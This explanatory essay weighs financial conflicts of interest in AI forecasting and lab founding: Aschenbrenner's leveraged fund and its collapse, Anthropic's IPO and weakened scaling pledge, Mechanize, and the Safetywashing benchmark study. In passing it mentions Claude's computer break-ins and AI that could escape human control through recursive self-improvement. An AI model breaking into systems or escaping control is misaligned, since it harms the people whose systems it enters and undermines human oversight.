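Aschenbrenner was open about the fund. In the first minute of the podcast, released on the same day as the essay, Patel said that his friend was starting an investment firm with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner gave the details more than four hours later, saying that an investor could perhaps make a hundred times their money if markets fully accepted that AGI was coming. Within three weeks, Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of an AGI investment firm. His personal website named the backers, according to a report in The Information that Caruso quoted on the EA Forum. His biography for the Stanford talk that September also named them.

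The essay itself was less helpful, because the opening note in the PDF (Aschenbrenner, 2024) mentions OpenAI but not the fund. An official who received the file from a colleague could easily have taken Aschenbrenner for a former lab researcher with no investments to promote. His short announcement, *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, began with the observation that virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming. The phrase comes from finance, but an ordinary reader would not have learned from it that he was about to invest on that basis.

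Readers who knew about the fund still had to guess what it held. Caruso's post described it as a fund for startups, but Goldman reported in 2025 that the fund bought shares in publicly traded companies. By 2026 it also owned a large stake in Anthropic, which was then private.

Patrick Collison and Friedman had both committed money by the time the essay came out, so its popularity cannot have persuaded them, although they may have seen a draft. They backed Aschenbrenner, a young man they already knew and thought brilliant. Collison had reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. The essay probably did more to attract later investors, such as Graham Duncan, a hedge fund veteran who found it provocative, put in his own money and became an adviser.

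### Money raised, assets and returns

Reports about the fund often confuse money raised, assets and returns. Money raised is what investors put in. Assets are what the fund holds on a given day, which may include investments bought with borrowed money. A return is the percentage gain or loss for someone invested throughout a particular period.

Early backers put about $225 million into the fund, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, having returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year. In June 2026, according to The Free Press, The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund had returned 1,000% over its two years, including 270% in the first five months of 2026.

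Estimates of the fund's peak size in July 2026 vary. The Free Press, citing CNBC, gives $45 billion in assets. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, calls the same $45 billion "capital", which would normally exclude borrowed money. Stanciuc says only that assets passed $20 billion. The fund reportedly lost 67% in July and had $10 billion left, so if nobody added or withdrew money, it would have started the month with about $30 billion of its investors' money. The $45 billion may have been a brief peak within the month, or it may have included borrowing.

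A return of 1,000% would have turned the early backers' $225 million into about $2.5 billion, too little to explain these totals. Most of the money in the fund at its peak therefore came from later investors or from the gains on their investments.

### What a 13F shows

Outsiders followed the fund mainly through form 13F, which large US investment managers must file within 45 days of each quarter's end. It lists their holdings of shares traded on US exchanges. As Goldman explains, it leaves out short positions, most derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) and investments listed abroad. It does include bought options on US shares. The fund's filing for early 2025 listed about $459 million of Intel call options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The form values options by the shares they cover, so the fund may have paid only a small fraction of that sum.

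*Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the filing released in February 2026 showed about $5.5 billion of exposure to US shares. The largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The form described holdings on the last day of December, not the current portfolio, and did not measure the fund's total size. The filing for 30 September 2026 showed only $1.58 billion, as the Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) reported in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. The fund was worth several times as much by then. The form did not have to include its stake in Anthropic or any shares it had bought in Seoul or Tokyo, where the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia are listed.

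A 13F is a limited check on someone who may be promoting their own investments, because it leaves out short positions. Aschenbrenner's filings confirmed that he owned the kind of company his essay implied would prosper. But a 13F would not reveal that a manager was shorting a company he had praised in public.

### The last week of July

Roytburg cites a Journal report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own that it had put into these bets. Borrowing to invest, known as leverage, multiplies gains and losses, and can force an investor to sell after its investments have lost value.

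Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $360, and the fund has only $60 left after subtracting its debt. If its lenders limit its holdings to four times its own money, it can keep only $240 of shares and must sell the other $120. A 10% fall in price has forced it to sell a third of its portfolio, and if the fund is large, those sales push the price down further.

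In July 2026, some of the fund's main holdings dropped by about 30% after investors began to doubt that the enormous spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. Shares in the software companies it had bet against rose. Banks demanded more collateral, so the fund sold shares to raise cash, which lowered prices further. The Journal reported that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were betting that it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run.

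Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic stake, but the deal collapsed. Early on 30 July he sold most of the public portfolio to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, for more than 10% below its market value, and used the cash to repay his lenders. Citadel later sold those holdings at a profit, according to Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026). With such a large discount, Citadel could have made money even if prices did not change, so its profit does not prove that Aschenbrenner had chosen well.

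In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Both figures come from Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. They are compatible, because together they imply that the fund gained about 439% in the first half of 2026. (Stanciuc mentions a return of exactly that size without giving the period.) An investor's result depended heavily on when they joined. These approximate values combine the letter's figures with the returns that the Journal reported in June:

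| When an investor put in $100 | Value on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| At the fund's launch in 2024 | $560 |
| Start of 2026 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $35 |

The Collisons and other early backers, who knew Aschenbrenner personally, were still far ahead if they had left their money in. Those who joined late, drawn by his reputation and the returns, were the most likely to have lost money. Someone who joined at the end of June would need a gain of about 186% to break even.

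### Does a personal stake prove conviction?

Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Goldman that the fund let Aschenbrenner put his money where his mouth was. The implied argument is that Aschenbrenner must believe his forecast, because he has staked his own wealth on it and will lose that wealth if it is wrong, a risk he would not take if he did not believe it.

There is decent evidence for the first step. The fund's spokesperson said that the founder had almost all of his net worth in it. But in 2024 that can't have been much by the standards of finance, since he had worked at OpenAI for about a year and refused his equity.

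A hedge fund manager usually keeps a share of the profits on other people's money, often 20%, but does not pay back a share of the losses. Suppose a manager invests $1 million of his own alongside $225 million from backers. If the fund doubles, he makes $46 million. If it halves, he loses $500,000 and perhaps his reputation. Aschenbrenner repeated a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him, because if AGI arrived, he would have turned his talents into capital before machines made them worthless, and if it didn't, he would still be clever and in his twenties.

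There is better evidence of his conviction than his stake. The document that OpenAI called a leak dates from 2023, and by his account OpenAI objected to its line about AGI in 2027 or 2028. A former colleague also remembered his talk at a company meeting, which previewed the essay's themes. He was therefore making roughly the same forecast at OpenAI before the fund existed. He almost certainly did not invent it to sell the fund, though he could still have exaggerated it later.

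### Does it give a motive to exaggerate?

On the opposite reading, Aschenbrenner has a reason to make the forecast sound more certain or more dramatic than he believes it is, because he profits if other people come to share his view of AI and his statements can change what they think.

He could profit from the essay through share prices and through fundraising. Someone who already owns shares in chip and power companies gains when others rush to buy them. But Situational Awareness, the fund, gives its founding date as September 2024, three months after the essay. If it had not yet bought much in June, convincing the market that AI was underpriced would only have raised the prices it had to pay, so a cynical trader would have bought before publishing. The essay could help with fundraising immediately, because a manager earns more by managing more money.

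In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner was a recently fired researcher whom most investors had never heard of. His influence had grown by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model and AI shares plunged. A large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst told colleagues that "Leopold says it's fine". By 2026 investors were combing through his filings to copy his purchases. Having many independent opinions helps protect a market, and that protection weakens when so many investors listen to the same person.

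Aschenbrenner's motive to exaggerate is real and grew with the fund, but it does not show that he did exaggerate. A reader can reasonably accept that he expects AI to advance very quickly while discounting how sure he sounds, since an investor's view of where things are heading is more believable than his stated confidence in it. The discount should be larger for the November 2026 letter than for the 2024 essay. In the letter he forecast that the frontier labs' combined annual revenue would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic was his largest investment in a private company. His wife, Avital Balwit, was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive when they married. His investors knew what the fund owned, but the letter reached a wider audience after a stock analyst posted it online.

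### The "theory of change"

Douglas also defended the fund as a way to improve the world, saying Aschenbrenner wanted a credible voice in finance so that powerful people would take AGI seriously. That matches what Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024. He said that most people who understood AI worked at the labs and could not speak freely, and that the fund would make him independent and put him in a position to advise important people. He also said there was a lot of money to be made.

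The plan did gain Aschenbrenner access, and by late 2025 technology executives, investors and policymakers were meeting him privately. Whether this made AI safer is much harder to establish. One commenter on Caruso's post pointed out that nothing in the essay explains why AI would go better if its author ran a hedge fund. Another could understand safety researchers investing their own savings in AI, but noted that Aschenbrenner was directing a far larger sum of other people's money, and that most of the gains would go to those people.

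Several former OpenAI colleagues were harsher. One told Goldman that people worried about extinction thought he had "sold out". Another argued that he had either stopped believing that AI could destroy humanity or was being disingenuous. But he could also have been sincere. One commenter understood him to put the chance of extinction or something similar at about 5% and to worry slightly more about a permanent dictatorship. Someone with those beliefs could want the United States to build AGI first and invest accordingly.

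Another colleague accepted that the excitement about AGI might be justified but still disapproved of raising money from it and of encouraging a race with China. This criticism applies even if Aschenbrenner is sincere. Aaronson similarly said that officials who wanted to speed up AI development would use the essay whatever its author believed. A former effective altruism strategist added that a fund of this size was meaningfully providing capital to the industry. That complaint was weaker when the fund mostly bought existing shares from other investors, because the companies receive nothing from such trades. It would be stronger for any shares the fund bought directly from Anthropic.

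Douglas's account and the critics' accounts deserve the same scrutiny. Douglas is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's and works for a company the fund invested in. The critics are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they have a financial interest or a grudge.

### How the forecasts have done

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, is the most detailed public scorecard and runs to 21 May 2026. The predictions about computing and energy in Aschenbrenner's essay did better than those about politics.

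Aschenbrenner argued that American natural gas could power enormous data centres. Dubach lists a 5-gigawatt project in West Texas by Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1, and more than 250 gigawatts of planned gas capacity nationwide. Aschenbrenner also cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD that the market for AI chips would reach $400 billion in 2027. AMD later reaffirmed that figure and predicted a larger market in later years, but this is weak confirmation because the original forecast was also AMD's.

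His political expectations fared worse. He warned strongly against building the most important data centres in the Gulf monarchies. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and by May 2026 a site with 5 gigawatts planned was under construction in the Emirates. The warning may still have been wise, but he had expected the government to take charge of AGI as a national security project, and it was helping private companies build abroad. That forecast is behind schedule, but his deadline for a government project has not passed, so it could still come true.

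He told Patel in 2024 that models would be smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and on almost any written test they now are. He also expected them to match the best experts by 2027 or 2028. That remains open, but AI is now visibly speeding up its own development, as his forecast assumed it would. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase, according to 晓静. At OpenAI, AI agents were doing about eight days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025.

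The Free Press, which was scathing about the fund, agreed that he had been right about AI arriving sooner than most people anticipated. But his successes are not independent. If spending on AI keeps growing, chip sales, data centres and electricity demand grow too, so one correct judgement about the trend produces several correct forecasts. That judgement was important, and most investors had not made it, but it shows little about his grasp of politics, where he was relying on different evidence.

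### Which skill carried over

His knowledge of AI clearly helped him as an investor. When the DeepSeek panic began, he and his director of research, Carl Shulman, were already following the company. They judged that the market was overreacting and bought. Not every success came from that knowledge. The Intel options gained value after the US government and the chipmaker Nvidia bought stakes in Intel, and observers reasonably wondered how much of the gain was luck.

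Managing borrowed money is a different skill from understanding AI. One former OpenAI colleague told Goldman in 2025 that they would not trust such a young manager without experience or strong governance. Professional investors were more impressed. The head of a leading hedge fund called the team more sophisticated about AI investing than anyone else he spoke to in public markets. He may well have been right, but he was praising the team's knowledge of AI, and the fund turned out to lack skill at controlling losses.

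Aschenbrenner told Patel that "not blowing up" was the firm's first and second task, and that it had to survive several wrong calls. When Patel brought up investors who had been right about the internet but bought and sold at the wrong times, he answered that timing was critical. They discussed Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund, where Shulman had once worked, as an example of a clever fund that had failed. Aschenbrenner understood the danger, but two years of very large gains may have made it seem less urgent.

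The investor Cliff Asness gave The Free Press this diagnosis: "You never go full Kelly." He was referring to the scientist John Kelly's formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest over many bets. On an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 20% of one's money each time. If the real chance is 55%, the right stake is only 10%, and someone who keeps staking 20% will end up roughly where they started, despite winning more often than they lose. Staking more than 20% leads towards ruin, so a slightly overconfident bettor can go broke even when right about the direction.

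A commentator can be that overconfident for years without consequence, but a leveraged investor who is 60% sure of a forecast when 55% was justified will borrow too much. Aschenbrenner's fame added a risk that the formula leaves out. People who had copied his purchases had reason to sell when he did, and rivals who knew his holdings could bet that he would be forced to sell. A less famous fund with the same shares and debts might have had more time to find a buyer.

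Since the collapse, the fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and it is not accepting new money for now. Dina reports that Aschenbrenner is hiring an experienced chief risk officer and has taken on a new chief compliance officer. He may eventually borrow again, but less than before. Meanwhile, his forecast has become bolder. In the November letter, he predicted that 2027 alone could bring roughly three years' worth of AI progress at the 2024 pace, that superintelligence would arrive in 2028, and that more than 400 companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American firms, might end up with little value.

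## From safety research to founding a company

Aschenbrenner asked investors to trust his forecast of AI. Founders of a frontier lab need more trust, because they are asking to build it. A reputation for safety can help them recruit researchers and attract investors and customers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) predicted in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies with better safety reputations would probably find it easier to attract the best talent and the most customers. They reasoned from incentives and did not measure the effect. The evidence for this effect is fairly good for recruits, ambiguous for investors and weak for customers.

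### What OpenAI's founders told each other

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research and work for everybody's benefit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, later sued it, and the dispute made the founders' early emails public.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, told Musk that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup." Sutskever said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

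A researcher who joined that winter because OpenAI promised openness would have wanted to know this. Safety was also one of Sutskever's reasons for sharing less later, because he thought published research might help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power build a dangerous system. So the email is good evidence that the founders knew openness attracted staff and expected to give it up, but not that they disbelieved in the mission.

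OpenAI's founders also relied on pay. On launch day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge counter-offers, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated all of them, but he wanted them to know that OpenAI would look after them. Because OpenAI offered both a cause and a large salary, we can't tell from its success in hiring how much the cause contributed.

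### Why researchers join and stay

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. They had scarce skills, and some might have refused to work for a lab they thought careless. Anthropic's reputation for safety let it hire people its rivals would have found harder to recruit.

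The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures are consistent with safety attracting staff, but a younger company whose shares are rising fast would attract them too. DeepMind kept almost as high a share of its employees, though safety is much less central to its public image.

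Staff who join for a mission can also turn against a company that seems to abandon it, as Coxon and others who resigned have shown. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

### What investors are paying for

Safe Superintelligence is a clear case of investors paying for a reputation. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded the company a month later with Daniel Gross, one of Aschenbrenner's backers, and the researcher Daniel Levy. They said it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. That September it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, with about ten employees. By April 2025 it still had no product, but investors had put in another $2 billion and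 reportedly valued it at $32 billion.

Investors had little to go on except the founders, and Sutskever was known for more than safety. He had worked on some of the most important advances in neural networks, and had also co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. Mira Murati's startup, Thinking Machines, is a rough comparison. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, also before releasing a product, but did not present itself mainly as a safety company. Investors were evidently willing to pay billions for people who had helped build OpenAI's models, whether or not those people promised safety. The higher valuation of Sutskever's company, $32 billion, could reflect his greater fame as a scientist.

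Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, is some evidence of what the company thinks investors want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. If investors paid extra for caution, the company would probably advertise it more. But safety may still help indirectly by attracting the researchers who build the models Anthropic sells.

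### What customers say they want

In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions for American companies. As reasons for moving to a different language model, 46% named security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. These answers are limited evidence that a safety brand attracts customers, because a company worried about "security and safety" may mostly be thinking about leaks of its own data, which have little to do with AI escaping human control.

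Customers' behavior is probably more informative. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered slow by the company's standards. He attributed the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. If he is right, many customers were choosing whichever product was better.

Caution can also lose sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's protections against biological weapons are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop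 using the company's technology, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

### Anthropic's offering

Several former employees told Nolan that the seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman had clashed personally. Five years later the founders took Anthropic public in the largest initial public offering on record. The following figures come from Ortutay's *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (2026), NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) and Nolan.

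| Anthropic's public offering, November 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Price per share | $83 (earlier range $70 to $78) |
| Money raised by the company | about $79.4 billion |
| Money raised by existing shareholders | about $2 billion |
| Value of the company at the offering price | $1.5 trillion |
| Value at the end of the first day | about $1.76 trillion |
| Signed commitments to spend on computing | $900 billion |

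Almost all of the money from the offering went to the company, so the founders did not use it to sell most of their shares. The sum is small beside the $900 billion Anthropic has promised to spend. The company must pay $70 billion of that within a year, which would use up most of what it raised. Mowshowitz put its cash before the offering at $131 billion.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder questions. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and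 employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors therefore have limited power either to make Anthropic less careful or to stop the founders if they become careless.

The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is striking language in a sales document but weak evidence of sincerity. Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so even a cynical lab would have a reason to print the warning.

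### Mechanize and the trust placed in Epoch AI

A reputation for neutral research can also help someone found a company. Epoch AI is a research group known for its data on AI trends, such as the growth in computing power used for training. In April 2025 three of its former staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn office jobs. Its declared goal was to automate all work. The founders put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn.

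Many people in AI safety were dismayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the news approximate confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on making AI more capable. Donors had supported Epoch partly to help society prepare for advanced AI. Some now wondered whether they had helped train the founders of a company that would speed up its development.

The founders' skills suited the job well, since people who know how to measure what AI can do should be good at designing tasks for it to practise on. They had not campaigned for slower progress, and Erdil and Barnett had argued openly that the danger of extinction was lower than many safety researchers believed, so critics could not fairly accuse them of abandoning a warning. The better complaint is that readers and donors had trusted Epoch as a neutral observer, and might have given or shared less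 if they had expected its staff to enter the industry. Mechanize's backers included Dwarkesh Patel and three of Aschenbrenner's backers: Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman and Gross.

In a later essay, the founders of Mechanize argued that full automation is inevitable and that people can only choose whether to hasten it. Founders who are much more worried about AI often start from a similar belief but conclude that careful people should build it first. Their argument works only if it also matters who leads, leading takes a great deal of capital, and a lab's safety commitments will survive competition.

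### Powerful AI is coming anyway

Altman's May 2015 email rested on this belief. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) likewise starts from a world in which many organisations can build powerful AI. In that world, one lab that stayed out would leave the work to the others.

The media scholar Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks technology develops where the money is, and that regulation can change where that money is. He also notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei proposed slowing down. They gave up nothing by doing so, but their response suggests that the people who call the pace of AI unstoppable have some control over it.

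A second objection is that founders who act on the belief that powerful AI is inevitable help make it true. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and some of their staff then left to create an alternative to OpenAI. Each new lab gave the others another rival to beat. Even if powerful AI is inevitable within thirty years, it might be avoidable within the next five, and those extra years would matter a lot for safety research.

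Founding a more careful AI lab can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lab that would otherwise lead has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful newcomer would have a 10% chance if it led, and it has a one in three chance of taking the lead. Founding the newcomer then reduces the overall risk to about 16.7%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time to prepare, and this adds five percentage points whichever lab leads, the risk becomes about 21.7%, which is higher than the original 20%.

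Amodei replies that a careful leader also puts pressure on its rivals to copy good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If the newcomer's example cut the rivals' risk by five points in the same calculation, the total would fall to about 18.3%, and founding the lab would again look worthwhile. There is some evidence of copying. After Anthropic published its rules for managing dangerous models in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. Nobody has measured whether this reduced the danger by more than the extra competition increased it.

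### It matters who leads

Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices AI developers make. They decide how strong to make the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, how carefully to train a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Labs seem to differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, so a lab's general reputation for safety is only a rough guide to how it performs at a particular task.

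These differences would matter much less if nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company looks good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods. In that case, a careful lab might fail a little later than a careless one, or sooner if it was ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could believe that and still think Anthropic's staff are more conscientious than its rivals'.

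Founders are also poor judges of whether they should lead, because people can nearly always find reasons why power would be safest with them. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AI to Google, and Anthropic's did not want to leave it to OpenAI, though both groups had reasons for their distrust.

### Leading takes capital

This premise has the best support, since Anthropic's $900 billion in computing commitments is far more than any charity could pay. Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid the pressure of selling products, but it still needed $3 billion from investors. By November 2025, Sutskever was telling Patel that releasing powerful AI gradually had value because it would let the public see what the AI does.

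The objection is that a lab worth $1.5 trillion has to grow enormously to satisfy its shareholders. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warns about the dangers of this process. The founders have voting control, but they still need money from lenders and investors, and most of their own wealth is presumably in Anthropic shares.

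A lab also probably does not have to lead to raise standards. Amodei wrote in October that being at the frontier makes the race to the top hugely more effective, and cited Anthropic's role in SB 53, a 2025 California law on AI safety, as one example. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored the law without building any models. Still, legislators may have found it easier to require safety frameworks because a leading company already published one and supported the bill.

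### Safety commitments will survive competition

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put adequate protections in place. This was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Holden Karnofsky joined the company to work on. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to take these steps unilaterally.

The company reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version commits Anthropic to holding back only if it is in the lead, and requires nothing to be done before a model is released. He worried that a company with no firm duty to pause would never prepare to do so.

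Anthropic's reasoning could be right, since a pause may achieve little if the least careful lab takes the lead. But this problem was predictable in 2023, and the original policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency. People who joined or praised the company because of the pledge had treated it as a promise to accept a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it when that disadvantage had become large. Until then, keeping the pledge had not required much, so it was weak evidence, like the hidden radical's first three terms. OpenAI had added an exception for less careful rivals to its own framework in April 2025, which suggests that labs can copy each other's looser rules as well as their good practices.

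Anthropic's record on military work is mixed. The Future of Life Institute counted it among the companies that had once banned military uses and later sought defence partnerships. But when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused to drop two narrower restrictions. The refusal has been expensive, and the company is still fighting the consequences in court.

Amodei listed nine costly decisions in his reply to Calvin. The clearest example is Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic had ready in February 2026. Anthropic gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei estimated that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The list also included support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and a gift of shares to a public benefit fund.

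By Spence's standard, delaying Mythos is much better evidence of sincerity than a pledge, because an insincere company would have wanted the sales. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, but suspected that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice. For example, releasing a model that was good at breaking into computers could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

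Calvin had a list of nine as well, including the weakened scaling policy, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

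So competition has already ended one important commitment, while others have survived it. A lab's supporters can reasonably expect it to be more careful than its rivals when that means a delay of a few months, but they have much less reason to expect it to stop when that means losing its place among the leading labs.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control. They said the company used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and they concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

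Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that safety researchers had signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Their agreement is more impressive because people who disagree that much are unlikely to have copied their view from one another. But they may have signed for incompatible reasons. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic is moving too fast, and an accelerationist because it supports regulation.

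Fame in mathematics isn't evidence that someone can judge an AI lab well, and some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Claude. Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has advised xAI on safety. Neither these interests nor Anthropic's shares show whether the charges are true.

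Some of the charges are stronger than others. Anthropic does warn about recursive self-improvement while pursuing it, and it did weaken the scaling policy. The word "quietly" in the statement is less fair, since the company published the new policy and the press covered it. Its lobbying record is mixed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, but Mowshowitz thought the company's leaked federal bill was not clearly better than no bill.

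Anthropic might be safer than every rival and still be taking risks that no company should take. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a level of risk that few people would call safe in an airline. A spokesperson told Nolan later that month that Anthropic had set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. This is a better answer to the accusation of hypocrisy than to the accusation of danger, because building AI while fearing it is consistent if one accepts all four premises, but that doesn't make AI any less dangerous.

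### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting improvements in AI's abilities as improvements in safety. The paper examines whether common safety tests, called benchmarks, measure anything different from general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to combine these into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and checked how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

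| Benchmark of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 multi-part questions, tracked general ability about as closely as the capability tests tracked one another, which was 67.5% on average. A lab could therefore improve its MT-Bench score just by training a larger model, then announce progress on alignment. Other safety properties behaved differently. For example, more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

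A high correlation means that a rising score is poor evidence of safety work beyond what the lab would have done anyway. The property being measured can still be important. People need AI systems to understand instructions, for example, and a more capable model may do so better. The team also warned that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Most of its members worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the organisation behind the November statement also produced the main evidence for the concept. However, the team published its code, so readers can check the calculation.

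Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback, which can make a model safer and also makes it more helpful to paying customers. They found only one paper on deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, and none on keeping control of models that might be untrustworthy. The labs may have done other safety work without publishing it, and they have since published much more on both subjects.

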